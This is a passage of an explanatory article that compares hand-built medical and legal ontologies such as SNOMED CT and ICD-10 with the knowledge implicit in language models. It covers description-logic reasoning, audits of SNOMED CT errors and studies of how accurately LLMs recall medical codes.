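# Implicit and explicit ontologies: can a language model stand in for a hand-built medical or legal one?

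## What explicit and implicit ontologies are

In computing, an ontology is a specification of the concepts in a field, the relations between them and the rules that govern them. Computer scientists took the word from philosophy, where ontology is the study of what exists. With an ontology of medicine, two hospitals can record the same disease under the same code, and a program can infer that a patient with diabetes has a disorder of the endocrine system, the glands that make hormones. People write an explicit ontology in a formal language, so that others can read it and programs can check it. Writing one for a field as large as medicine or law takes experts years.

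Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire much of the same material from ordinary text. A model's implicit ontology is the set of concepts, relations and rules that it has absorbed in training and that show only through its answers. In *The illusory goal of automating ontology development*, Neuhaus and Hastings reject the view that the slow work of building ontologies is now unnecessary because the model already contains what the experts know and a good prompt will bring it out. How far that view holds depends on which part of an ontology one wants to replace and how one uses the model.

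### From glossary to logic

In the best-known definition, the computer scientist Tom Gruber called an ontology an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". Gruber (2009) explains in *Ontology* that a conceptualization is the set of things that people presume to exist in an area of interest and the relations among them. Critics object that the definition is too broad because it admits anything from a simple glossary to a theory in predicate logic. Gruber accepts the breadth and answers that an ontology is an engineering tool, defined by its use.

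The language of an ontology determines what a machine can check, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* sorts ontologies on this basis. A glossary defines terms in prose, and no program can tell whether two of those definitions conflict. A taxonomy arranges concepts as parents and children, and the only mistake a program can find in it is a loop, where A is an ancestor of B and B of A. Description logics, a family of restricted logics, let authors define a concept by its relations to other concepts, and a reasoner can then derive what follows and detect contradictions. The restrictions guarantee that the reasoner will finish. Full first-order logic can express more, but a program that looks for a contradiction in it may run forever if there is none.

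### One example in four layers

SNOMED CT is a large medical ontology for health records. The table shows five of its concepts and leaves out some intermediate ones. The codes come from *Gestational diabetes mellitus*, a page on Find-A-Code, a commercial look-up service.

| Concept | Identifier | Lies under |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | 64572001 | Clinical finding |
| Disorder of endocrine system | 362969004 | Disease |
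| Diabetes mellitus | 73211009 | Disorder of endocrine system |
| Complication occurring during pregnancy | 609496007 | Clinical finding |
| Gestational diabetes mellitus | 11687002 | Diabetes mellitus; Complication occurring during pregnancy |

Suppose a health service adds its own rule that patients with diabetes mellitus pay nothing for medicines unless diet alone controls their diabetes. The example now has four layers, and a system can succeed on any of them while failing on the others.

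Identifiers are the codes in the middle column. A concept's number has no human-readable meaning, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model*. Other ontologies number the same disease differently. Gestational diabetes is 11687002 in SNOMED CT, HP:0009800 in the Human Phenotype Ontology and MONDO:0005406 in the Mondo disease ontology, according to *Gestational diabetes*, an entry in the US National Institutes of Health's MedGen database. Nobody can deduce these codes from medical knowledge, so people have to memorise them or look them up.

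The concept hierarchy consists of is-a links. Concept D subsumes concept C if every C is a D, which logicians write C ⊑ D. Subsumption passes along a chain of links. For example, gestational diabetes is a type of diabetes and diabetes is an endocrine disorder, so gestational diabetes is an endocrine disorder, even though nobody entered that link by hand. A concept may have several parents, as gestational diabetes does, and the hierarchy is then a network with many routes to the top.

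Definitions and axioms state what makes something an instance of a concept. An axiom is a statement that the authors of an ontology lay down as true. Dilworth, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries*, give the formal definition of one concept in the table:

Disorder of endocrine system ≡ Disease ⊓ ∃ finding site . Structure of endocrine system

An endocrine disorder is defined as any disease whose finding site is some structure of the endocrine system. Suppose an editor adds a new inflammation, records it as a disease and gives the thyroid gland as its finding site. If the ontology already lists the thyroid as an endocrine structure, a reasoner will automatically classify the new concept as an endocrine disorder. Many concepts have no such definition. SNOMED International calls a concept "primitive" when its stated characteristics are not enough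 to distinguish it from neighbouring concepts, and TermHub's terminology browser entry *Diabetes mellitus* lists diabetes as primitive. A reasoner can therefore draw conclusions from a diagnosis of diabetes, but it cannot identify diabetes from a list of properties. A definition can also be plain prose, which people can understand but a reasoner cannot use. GlyCosmos' *gestational diabetes*, for example, reproduces the Disease Ontology's definition, "A diabetes mellitus that manifests during pregnancy."

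Applying the rules to a case requires facts about a particular person. Suppose a pregnant woman has gestational diabetes and injects insulin. The hierarchy classifies gestational diabetes as diabetes mellitus, so the rule covers her. The exception for diabetes controlled by diet alone does not apply because she injects insulin, so she pays nothing. If she stopped the insulin and controlled her blood sugar by diet alone, she would have to pay, although her diagnosis and its code would not change.

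A doctor may understand gestational diabetes thoroughly without ever having seen its code, 11687002, and a billing clerk may know the code by heart and still misread an exception to a rule about the condition. Programs can also have one ability without the other, so testing whether a model can produce codes doesn't show whether it can apply rules, or vice versa.

### Classifications and legal rules

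The International Classification of Diseases, whose tenth revision is ICD-10, looks like an ontology, but the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains it so that countries can compare their figures on illness and death. According to the instruction manual, *International statistical classification of diseases and related health problems 10th revision* (WHO, 2016), a statistical classification needs a limited number of mutually exclusive categories that together cover every condition. Each disease must have one well-defined place, so that nobody counts it twice, and rare conditions go into residual categories for "other" diseases.

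Gestational diabetes is a kind of diabetes in SNOMED CT but lies outside the diabetes block in ICD-10. That block, E10 to E14, is titled "Diabetes mellitus". In NHS's *Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases*, the English health service's online edition of the chapter, every category in the block excludes diabetes in pregnancy and refers the coder to O24, among the pregnancy codes. Neither arrangement is a mistake, and tables exist to translate between them. For example, Nictiz's *diabetes gravidarum tijdens partus*, a page from the Dutch terminology browser, maps the SNOMED CT concept for gestational diabetes in childbirth to O24.4. But a program that treats the ICD-10 classification as an is-a hierarchy will make mistakes. If the health service had written its rule for "conditions coded E10 to E14" instead of "diabetes mellitus", the woman on insulin would have to pay.

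A body of legal rules differs from both. It sets out what follows when certain conditions are met, for example that a person owes tax, is a citizen, or pays nothing for medicines. It also contains concepts and definitions, but these are binding because a legislature enacted them, whether or not they describe the world well. Editors can correct an ontology that puts a disease in the wrong place, but a strange statutory definition of "income" remains the law until someone amends it. Legal rules also rely heavily on exceptions, and on exceptions to those exceptions, so applying them in a different order can change the result.

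Together, the three cover all four layers. Classifications provide the most heavily used codes, SNOMED CT provides the hierarchy and the formal definitions, and law provides some of the rules that are hardest to apply to cases. In each, experts have written down by hand what a language model might have learned from text.

### How a model holds knowledge in its weights

A language model is a mathematical function whose weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it responds. Training sets these weights. For each passage of text, the training program has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. In medical writing, "gestational diabetes is a form of" is followed by "diabetes" far more often than by "fracture". After enough text, the weights reflect this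 pattern, and the model will answer a question about the relation even though nobody entered it as a fact. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as pairs of diagnoses and codes.

A trained language model has no entries to read. Its training text may well include complete ontologies, as Köhler and Neuhaus (2024) point out in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, but training treats them like any other document, and the model contains no copy of them. The weights also have no separate place for each concept. A single component of a model can encode several unrelated features, which Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, link to the fact that models can represent more features than they have dimensions. A single fact can also be spread over several places. In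 a well-designed database, every query about a fact draws on the same record. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, argue that a language model lacks this property because the same fact can depend on different weights when the question is multiple-choice and when it is open. Correcting the answer to one form of question may therefore leave the answer to another unchanged.

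Köhler and Neuhaus conclude that a language model has no implicit ontology in the strict sense. It contains no ontology document, and they argue that it has no stable conceptualization either, because a small change of prompt can produce a contradictory sentence. They propose instead to study which categories a model's texts presuppose. Such contradictions do not settle whether models have concepts, since human experts contradict themselves too, but they do show that an implicit ontology is a pattern in a model's answers. Researchers can estimate it by asking many questions in many wordings, though the estimate can change with the wording.

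### Three ways to use a model

There are three ways to ask a model whether the woman on insulin must pay, and readers can easily misunderstand published results if they don't know which one the researchers used.

The simplest way to use a language model is to ask it a question and supply nothing else. The model then answers from its weights alone, or, as *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, without help from external knowledge bases. To get the answer right, the model must have learned during training the link between gestational diabetes and diabetes, the rule, and its exception, and it must combine them correctly. If the health service changed the rule after the training text was collected, the model could not have learned the new version.

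One can also give the model the text of the rule along with the question. This is called retrieval when a program finds the text by searching an outside source. *Co-LMLM* (2026) notes that most retrieval methods add outside text and leave the knowledge in the weights largely unchanged. A model may therefore have the current rule in its prompt and an older version in its weights. Success here shows that the model can read and apply a text, but not that the text was unnecessary, because somebody had to write it and keep it up to date.

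In the remaining arrangement, the model only translates the woman's records into formal statements, such as `condition(patient, gestational_diabetes)` and `treatment(patient, insulin)`, and passes them to a symbolic solver, a program that computes answers from formal rules and facts. Many solvers use Prolog, a programming language in which programs consist of logical rules. The solver holds the is-a links and the exemption rule, and works out that the patient pays nothing. It will return the same answer every time it is given the same statements, and a person can follow each step. The weak point is the translation. If the records mention a careful diet and a low dose of insulin, and the model writes down only the diet, the solver will produce a wrong bill even though its reasoning is valid. When experts have formalised and checked the rules, a mistake by the model affects one patient, but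 if the model wrote the rules as well, one mistake can affect every patient the rule covers.

### The trade-off

The case for relying on a model rests on cost, coverage and flexibility. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge in logic, took large investments and remained incomplete. Even Wikidata, which volunteers build, needs continual curation. A model doesn't have to be built separately for each field. It can take a doctor's shorthand or a patient's own description as input, and it will attempt cases that no one has written an entry for.

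Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is easier to check, keep consistent and update in a controlled way. A person can read a piece of it, trace it to its source, test it and correct it without retraining anything. Gao and colleagues hold that knowledge in weights offers these properties weakly or not at all. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes a similar trade-off from an engineering perspective, in which knowledge inside a model can be efficient to use but is often less transparent and harder to edit safely.

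Neuhaus and Hastings also question whether a language model would be consistent. Experts in most fields disagree, often without noticing, and much of the work of building an ontology is getting them to a working agreement. A model that has learned from both sides of a dispute may answer "Is an X a kind of Y?" with yes on one occasion and no on another. They make an exception for an ontology that merely represents a standard document, because the agreement already exists. A statute is close to such a document, so their objection has more force in medicine than in law, where the legislature has already settled the wording and the difficulty is interpreting it and keeping up with amendments.

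A reasoner can show that an ontology does not contradict itself, but not that the doctors who wrote it were right. A language model saves work only as long as nobody has to check each of its answers by hand. Explicit and implicit ontologies differ most when something changes. If the health service abolishes the exception for diet, an editor can delete one condition from the explicit rule and rerun old cases to see which results change. Changing a specific fact in a model's weights usually takes additional training, which, according to *Co-LMLM*, often reduces the model's general ability. The alternative is to supply the new rule with every question and check that the old one no longer affects the answers.

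## SNOMED CT: how a medical ontology is built and checked

SNOMED CT, the ontology behind the gestational diabetes example, is one of the largest clinical terminologies. Health services use it to record diagnoses, symptoms and procedures, and researchers use its hierarchy to find groups of patients. Researchers have also audited it for about twenty years, so there is good evidence about its mistakes.

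### Origin, size and upkeep

SNOMED CT dates from 2002, when the College of American Pathologists merged its medical vocabulary with one from the British National Health Service. According to the encyclopedia article *SNOMED CT*, the College transferred the rights in April 2007 to an international non-profit organisation that now trades as SNOMED International. SNOMED International's *2023 Annual Report* lists 48 members, each a government agency or another body that its government considers suitable. SNOMED CT is also used outside the member countries, and SNOMED International puts the total at more than 80 countries in its strategy for 2025 to 2030.

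The January 2015 release of SNOMED CT had 311,436 concepts. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* (López-García and Schulz, 2016) counted 102,217 clinical findings (including diseases), 54,063 procedures, 32,912 organisms and 30,774 body structures among them. By September 2023, the US Edition, which adds American content to the international core, had 370,014 concepts (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*). A new International Edition appears every month, and the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) distributes it to American users. NLM's download page, *SNOMED CT International Edition* (2026), lists 30 October 2026 as the release date of the November edition.

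In 2023 SNOMED International had an income of $13.2 million and spent $9.4 million on "cost of sales" and $4.4 million on administration. Its summary accounts do not show how much of this paid for editing, and they would not include the time of outside contributors. The release notes in SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) credit several such contributors, including the American health care company Kaiser Permanente and Orphanet, a reference source on rare diseases. Users can also submit requests for changes.

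### How a reasoner places a new concept

SNOMED CT has two versions. The stated version contains the links and definitions that editors enter. A reasoner then computes the inferred version, which adds the is-a links that follow logically from these. Most people use the inferred version.

An editor who adds an inflammation of the thyroid, as in the earlier example, has to write only the first of these three statements, because the ontology already contains the other two:

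1. Inflammation of thyroid ≡ Disease ⊓ (∃ finding site . Thyroid structure) ⊓ (∃ morphology . Inflammation)
2. Thyroid structure ⊑ Structure of endocrine system
3. Disorder of endocrine system ≡ Disease ⊓ (∃ finding site . Structure of endocrine system)

The sign ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one". By definition, every inflammation of the thyroid is a disease and has a site in the thyroid. The thyroid is an endocrine structure, and any disease with a site in an endocrine structure is a disorder of the endocrine system. The reasoner therefore places the new concept, inflammation of the thyroid, under disorder of the endocrine system and under every concept above it.

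The reasoner can take the last step only because endocrine disorder is fully defined, rather than primitive like diabetes.

López-García and Schulz give a similar example from SNOMED CT itself. The editors define a neoplasm (tumour) of the kidney as a neoplastic disease with a site in the kidney, and the reasoner infers that it is a kidney disease. Baader, Schulz and colleagues, in *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, contrast this method with "hierarchy engineering", in which an editor has to place each new concept in the hierarchy by hand. With hundreds of thousands of concepts, an editor would easily overlook one of several correct parents.

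### Why the logic is so restricted

In SNOMED CT's logic, authors can join conditions with "and" and require that a concept has some relation to at least one thing of a given kind. They cannot use "or" or "only". For example, they can define a disease that affects the kidney and has a bacterial cause, but not a disease that affects the kidney or the bladder.

These limits make the computation manageable. The reasoner repeatedly applies a small set of rules, such as the one that passes is-a links along a chain. Each application adds a statement, and the reasoner stops when no rule produces a new one. The 370,014 concepts allow at most about 137 billion is-a statements, one for each ordered pair, and the reasoner never has to check most of these pairs because no definition connects the two concepts. The reasoner runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed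 power of the ontology's size.

Allowing "or" would remove this guarantee. If a disease affects the kidney or the bladder, a reasoner may have to check both possibilities, and twenty such choices can produce more than a million combinations.

Baader and colleagues report that Snorocket, a reasoner designed for this logic, could classify all of SNOMED CT in less than a minute. A reasoner for more expressive logics took about 17 minutes in a separate test on an ordinary desktop computer with 4 GB of memory. Both are fast enough for editors to recompute the whole hierarchy after a change and see its effects.

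### Fingers and hands

The restrictions make anatomy hard to represent. A finger is part of a hand, but it is not a kind of hand, so an is-a link from finger to hand would be wrong. The ontology must still classify a finger injury as a hand injury, because doctors expect a search for hand injuries to return injured fingers. But it must not classify amputation of a finger as amputation of the hand, or a search for hand amputations would return patients who have lost only one finger.

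The basic form of the logic has no way to state that part-of passes along a chain, so that a part of a finger is also part of the hand. SNOMED CT's designers worked around this by giving each body part three concepts:

| Concept | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Entire hand | A whole hand |
| Hand part | Anything that is part of a hand but not the whole of it |
| Hand structure | A whole hand or any part of one |

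The finger has the same three concepts, and ordinary is-a links connect the two sets:

Entire finger ⊑ Finger structure ⊑ Hand part ⊑ Hand structure

Every link in this chain is a correct is-a statement, because a finger, or any part of one, is part of a hand, and any part of a hand counts as a hand structure.

Editors then choose which concept to use in each definition. They define a finger injury as an injury located in a finger structure, and a hand injury as one located in a hand structure. Since every finger structure is a hand structure, the reasoner classifies the finger injury as a hand injury. For amputations, the editors use the entire body part, so the location is an entire finger for a finger amputation and an entire hand for a hand amputation. An entire finger is not an entire hand, so the reasoner does not classify a finger amputation as a hand amputation.

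The triplets work only if editors choose the right concept each time. If an editor defines amputations by structures instead of entire parts, the reasoner will classify amputation of a finger as amputation of the upper limb. It will give no warning, because the conclusion follows from what the editor wrote. The triplets also make it easy to confuse is-a with part-of. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) lists the mixing of these two relations among the ontology's most important errors.

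Baader and colleagues proposed replacing the extra concepts with two relations, using a slightly more expressive logic in which reasoning still takes polynomial time. "Has location" would carry over from a part to the whole, which suits injuries, and "has exact location" would not, which suits amputations. Classification became faster in their experiments because the ontology no longer needed two auxiliary concepts for every body part. But to stay compatible with existing uses of those concepts, the new version had to preserve all the old is-a links, and that required a rule that OWL 2, the standard web language for ontologies, does not allow. SNOMED International still maintains the triplets, and it updated and validated its published list of them for the July 2026 release.

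### Consistency and truth

A reasoner tests whether an ontology is consistent, meaning that all its statements could be true together. It does not test whether they are true. If an editor entered diabetes as a kind of fracture, the reasoner would accept the entry, because nothing in the ontology rules it out, and would infer that gestational diabetes is a fracture too.

In SNOMED CT, even the consistency test is weak. A reasoner can find a contradiction only if the ontology has axioms that exclude something, for example that nothing can be both a procedure and a body structure. López-García and Schulz point out that SNOMED CT had no such axioms, so a reasoner could never detect that an editor's is-a link contradicted the rest of the ontology. Editors have other safeguards, such as rules about which attributes a concept may have, but these cannot establish that a medical statement is correct.

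Wei and Bodenreider (2010), in *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance*, investigated why a reasoner had missed two mistakes that human experts found. They distinguish logical errors, which a reasoner can detect if its logic is expressive enough, from errors of content, such as wrong or missing links. SNOMED CT's editors remove the detectable logical errors before each release, so the errors that reach users are errors of content.

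One of the mistakes was that SNOMED CT listed "specimen obtained by amputation" and "surgical excision sample" side by side, although the experts judged that an amputation specimen is a kind of excision sample. It also listed the corresponding procedures, amputation and excision, side by side. Because the link was missing in both places, the two parts of the ontology were consistent and the reasoner detected no error. Wei and Bodenreider corrected only the procedures, by placing amputation under excision. When they ran the reasoner again, it automatically moved the amputation specimen under "surgical excision sample".

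The other mistake was a duplicate. SNOMED CT had "leukocyte specimen" as a child of "white blood cell sample", although "leukocyte" is the medical term for a white blood cell. "White blood cell sample" was fully defined but "leukocyte specimen" was primitive, so the reasoner could not infer that they were equivalent. It did so after Wei and Bodenreider completed the definition of "leukocyte specimen".

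In both cases people noticed the problem because a program had grouped concepts with similar relationships, which made the odd ones easier to spot. Other audits give some indication of how common such errors are, which two chosen cases cannot. *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* (Agrawal, 2018) examined 50 randomly chosen sets of procedures with similar names and found inconsistent modelling in 58% of the sets and in 29% of their 146 concepts. These rates probably do not apply to SNOMED CT as a whole, because Agrawal designed the method to find places where inconsistencies were likely.

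Incomplete definitions are a wider problem, because a reasoner can only use what editors have written down. López-García and Schulz cite a 2007 analysis in which 51% of concepts had no stated difference from their parent apart from the is-a link. In their own study, they found that editors had used 852 combinations of relationships to describe concepts, and more than 30% of these occurred only once. A sample of 50 one-off combinations contained omissions, redundancies and inconsistencies, which suggests that different editors had described similar concepts in different ways.

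### Errors in common diseases

Mistakes also affected some of the most common conditions in medicine. In *Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, Rector, Brandt and Schneider (2011) examined a subset of SNOMED CT that contains the diagnoses doctors most often use to summarise a patient's problems, to see whether the hierarchy was good enough for two practical projects. When a concept had an unsuitable ancestor or lacked one it should have had, they looked for the cause. They then changed the suspected cause and reran the reasoner to confirm that this removed the error without creating others.

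They found that SNOMED CT classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen and placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen. It also failed to classify myocardial infarction (heart attack) as ischaemic heart disease (heart disease caused by poor blood supply). Most of the problems were systematic. For instance, a mistake in how editors modelled anatomy could put many body parts in the wrong region, along with the diseases that affect them.

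Rector and colleagues concluded that using a description logic was "both part of the problem and part of the solution", since it spread these errors but also helped to find and repair them. In many cases they could identify the original fault only with a reasoner, and correcting it usually repaired similar errors elsewhere.

SNOMED CT places diabetes several levels below "disease of the abdomen". A doctor who records diabetes may never notice this, but Rector and colleagues point out that software follows the hierarchy literally. A researcher who searches a database for all patients with abdominal disease will therefore get everyone with diabetes.

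In this preliminary study, Rector and colleagues did not try to find every error, and they acknowledged that experts might disagree with some of their judgements. The work took less than three person-months, and they estimated that a small team with better tools could thoroughly check the whole subset in under two years. They recommended that editors keep a collection of tests, as programmers do, and run it before each release. One test might check that heart attack is still classified under ischaemic heart disease. Such a test can catch content errors that a reasoner would not detect, because a person has specified the correct answer in advance.

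### How wrong links change the results of a search

Hao and colleagues measured how these errors affect searches for patients. They used health records from about 7 million people in the United States, with some 567 million diagnosis entries. A search for a disease returned every patient with that diagnosis or any diagnosis below it in the hierarchy. A missing is-a link therefore leaves out relevant patients, and a wrong link adds irrelevant ones.

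Hao and colleagues collected 407 missing and 48 wrong links from their earlier audits. Programs had flagged these possible errors, and medical or terminology experts had confirmed them. For each error, the researchers compared the search results with and without the correction. The table gives some of their examples.

| Search | Error in the hierarchy | Patients returned | Patients after correction |
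|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis of knee | Osteoarthritis of knee missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Arthritis of spine | Spondylosis missing | 197,609 | 945,118 |
| Traumatic blister | Infected traumatic blister of trunk missing | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Toxic metabolic encephalopathy | Toxic encephalopathy wrongly included | 192,904 | 153,319 |
| Dissecting aneurysm of cerebral artery | Dissection of cerebral artery wrongly included | 345 | 5 |

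The search for knee arthritis found only 7% of the patients it should have, because SNOMED CT did not list osteoarthritis of the knee as a kind of knee arthritis. A researcher who relied on this search would have studied an unrepresentative minority of patients. The missing link for infected blisters made almost no difference.

The osteoarthritis error affected broader searches less because osteoarthritis of the knee has other routes to the top of the hierarchy, so a search for a more general group of diseases can still find it. Hao and colleagues found that, despite the error, searches for arthritis of the knee and all the concepts above it returned an average of 87% of the right patients.

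The study's experts judged that toxic metabolic encephalopathy, a brain disorder, is a kind of toxic encephalopathy, but SNOMED CT had the link the other way round. A reasoner cannot detect this error because either direction is consistent on its own.

In statistical tests, missing links significantly reduced the share of relevant patients found, and wrong links significantly increased the share of irrelevant ones. These results were almost inevitable, because Hao and colleagues compared each result with a perfect score, which an error can only lower. The sizes of the individual effects, which range from negligible to very large, are more informative. The study also covered only searches for a single concept, while real studies often combine several concepts.

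Many more errors probably remain. In an earlier audit of the March 2022 edition, a program proposed 3,228 missing links, and an expert confirmed 89 of a random sample of 100. If the sample was representative, that program alone found nearly 2,900 omissions.

### Repairs and the use of language models

Editors correct many of the errors, though it can take years. The earlier audits had identified 812 missing links in editions from 2015 to 2022. By September 2023, SNOMED CT contained 368 of them, or 45%. It also no longer contained 19 of the 67 wrong links that the researchers had identified in the March 2022 edition.

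SNOMED International publishes a list of known issues whose solutions the editors have agreed on but not yet applied, sometimes deliberately. According to the July 2026 release notes, the editors may lack time within a monthly cycle, or may fear that a late change would disrupt the release.

That release shows what routine maintenance involves. The editors reviewed more than 100 findings caused by alcohol and made their names consistent. They added formal modelling to eight measurements, including blood viscosity, and withdrew a group of vague concepts. They also added about 400 concepts for chromosome bands, which they will use to define chromosomal disorders. Much of this work concerned names and coverage, but the new modelling gives the reasoner more information from which to draw inferences.

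Medical knowledge also changes, so concepts can need revision even when they are consistent. SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications* (2026) include a plan to revise the concepts for neuroendocrine tumours in December 2026, to match the latest edition of the World Health Organization's tumour classification.

Researchers have begun to use language models for this work. Hao and colleagues cite experiments that used BERT, an early language model, to suggest where new concepts belong in SNOMED CT. Hao and colleagues also drew 216 of their 812 missing links from an audit that used deep learning, the technique behind language models. The audit program examined the concepts' names, definitions and positions in the hierarchy. Two experts then had to agree that a proposed link was really missing, so a false suggestion would take up their time but not enter the ontology.

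SNOMED International also has plans for AI across the organisation, according to its *2025 Annual Report Captures Key Activities and Achievements* (2026), but the report does not describe any use in quality assurance.

Language models can also make the existing ontology easier to search. Dilworth and colleagues analysed 54,986 searches from December 2025 in a SNOMED CT browser and found that only 15.1% matched the wording of a concept. They trained language models on SNOMED CT's hierarchy to match other phrases to the closest broader concept. For example, "cold-induced tingling in fingers" would lead to abnormal sensation in a finger. Their method found suitable concepts more often than searches by wording or by general similarity of meaning. The models learned which concepts are broader than others from is-a links supplied by editors and a reasoner.

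## Medical codes: what models recall and what extra training adds

A program can use SNOMED CT's hierarchy only if the patient's record contains the right code. Researchers can also test a language model more strictly on codes than on any other part of an ontology, because each answer is either right or wrong and a program can mark thousands of them. They have tested models from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 this way, and none came close to recalling all the codes of a large medical ontology without outside help. The models recalled common codes much better than rare ones and often answered with codes that do not exist.

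Models almost never invent codes when a search program supplies real ones to choose from. Further training can add codes to a model's weights, but mostly those in the training set, and the model may lose others.

### Why codes test memory

In the Gene Ontology (GO), which describes the functions of genes and of the molecules they produce, kidney development is GO:0001822. Kidney morphogenesis, the process that gives the kidney its shape, is GO:0060993. The names are similar, but the numbers are not, so if a model gives the right number, the name and number almost certainly appeared together in its training text. Questions about meaning test memory less reliably, because a model could work out from the words alone that kidney development is a kind of organ development.

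But a model may understand a concept and still give the wrong code, because authors often write about a disease without giving its code. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on two ontologies that differ in how often articles include their codes. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) lists signs of disease such as ataxia, or poor coordination. The average HPO term appeared in 30,903 articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, but the average code appeared in only 1.1. In the part of GO that names the components of a cell, the average term appeared in 3,962 articles and the average code in 9.9.

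GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of the HPO terms and 17.8% of the GO terms, and Llama's results were similar. Both models did worse on HPO, whose concepts appear in more articles than GO's but whose codes appear in fewer.

Some codes are less arbitrary than others. The first letter of an ICD-10 code usually indicates the chapter, so a model that associates E with hormonal and metabolic diseases can come close to the right code for a type of diabetes without having memorised it. Gene symbols carry even more meaning, as with TP53, which abbreviates "tumor protein p53". Results for codes like these reflect some inference from the name as well as memory.

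### Common and rare codes

*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of this question. It tested four models, all now old, by giving them the official name of a concept and asking for its code. The concepts came from GO, the shorter ICD-10 codes, Uberon (an ontology of animal anatomy) and a sample of Wikidata. The table shows how many codes each model got right.

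| Source of codes | Concepts tested | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | 11,494 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 24.9% | 37.5% |
| Gene Ontology | 42,854 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| Uberon | 15,543 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Wikidata | 30,000 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

GPT-4 produced only 12,308 different codes for the 42,854 GO concepts, so it must have given the same code for many different names. Codes that do not exist made up 30% of its errors on ICD-10 and 8% of its errors on GO.

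To find out why models recalled some codes and not others, Bombieri and colleagues used Google to count the web pages that contained both a concept's exact name and its code. They sorted the concepts into 50 groups by page count and compared each group's rank with its average accuracy. For GPT-4, the rank correlation was 0.98 on GO and 0.92 on ICD-10, where 1 would mean that accuracy rose with every step up in frequency. GPT-4 got every code right in some of the most common GO groups. Individual concepts probably follow the pattern less closely, because averaging hides the differences within a group.

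The correlation does not prove that frequent exposure caused the better recall, since common codes may also belong to simpler concepts. But Pythia's results support the exposure explanation. Its developers disclosed its training data, which included articles from PubMed. Of the 15,543 Uberon codes, 15,494 never appear in PubMed, and Pythia got none of the 15,543 right.

Bombieri and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers stayed the same when they asked in five languages or at eleven temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. GPT-3.5's answers about GO were most stable for the most common codes, which it also usually got right. The researchers take this stability as a sign that a model has memorised a code. Repeating a question at temperature zero didn't help them identify memorised codes, because the models' wrong answers were then as consistent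 as their right ones.

### Five classifications in both directions

In *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026) ran a similar test on eight models whose weights anyone can download. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B did best overall. The table gives its highest score on each classification.

| Classification | What it covers | Codes | Correct | Share |
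|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 | Diseases | 12,542 | 4,007 | 31.9% |
| ATC | Medicines | 6,799 | 1,902 | 28.0% |
| ICF | Disability and everyday functioning | 1,374 | 87 | 6.3% |
| GO | Functions of genes | 42,271 | 2,472 | 5.8% |
| ICD-11 | Diseases | 30,966 | 91 | 0.3% |

ICD-11 succeeds ICD-10 and covers largely the same diseases. Even when Lunardi and colleagues pooled the answers of all eight models in every version of the test, 99.2% of ICD-11 codes never came up correctly, compared with about a third of ICD-10 codes. They attribute this near-total failure to a shortage of training text that uses the new codes, which the World Health Assembly adopted only in 2019.

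The researchers tried four kinds of prompt, including some that gave three examples and some that told the model to reason step by step. None helped consistently, as one would expect in a test of memory, because reasoning cannot recover a code that the model has not learned. Medical specialisation did not help much either. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, got at most 7% of the ICD-10 codes right, while Mistral Small 3.2, a general model of similar size, got 20%.

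Lunardi and colleagues also gave the models a code and asked for its official description. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced 2,131 ICD-10 descriptions word for word, but for 1,189 of these it had failed to produce the code from the description. The researchers suggest that this mismatch comes from the "reversal curse", a tendency of language models that have learned "A is B" not to learn "B is A".

Lunardi and colleagues counted the steps in the hierarchy between each wrong answer and the right one. In 290 of 320 comparisons, the wrong answers were significantly closer to the right ones than chance would predict. In ICD-10 this is partly because similar diseases have similar codes. Similar GO concepts don't have similar numbers, yet in the earlier study the names of GPT-4's wrong GO concepts often shared words with the right name. So a model can learn roughly which codes go with which subject without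 learning the exact code that a health record needs.

### Invented codes in hospital notes

These tests gave the models a concept's official name, which doctors seldom write in full. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. All three models already have successors, which may recall more codes.

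The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing system for the same task, and they used their own software to help label the test set. Another language model removed the 13% of the software's labels that looked wrong. The rest were added to an existing set of human labels and took priority where the two overlapped. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this method favours their product, which scored 88%. The method may also have lowered the language models' scores, since a reasonable code counted as wrong if it was broader or narrower than the one the software chose. It has little effect on the count of invented codes, because whether a code exists does not depend on who labelled the notes.

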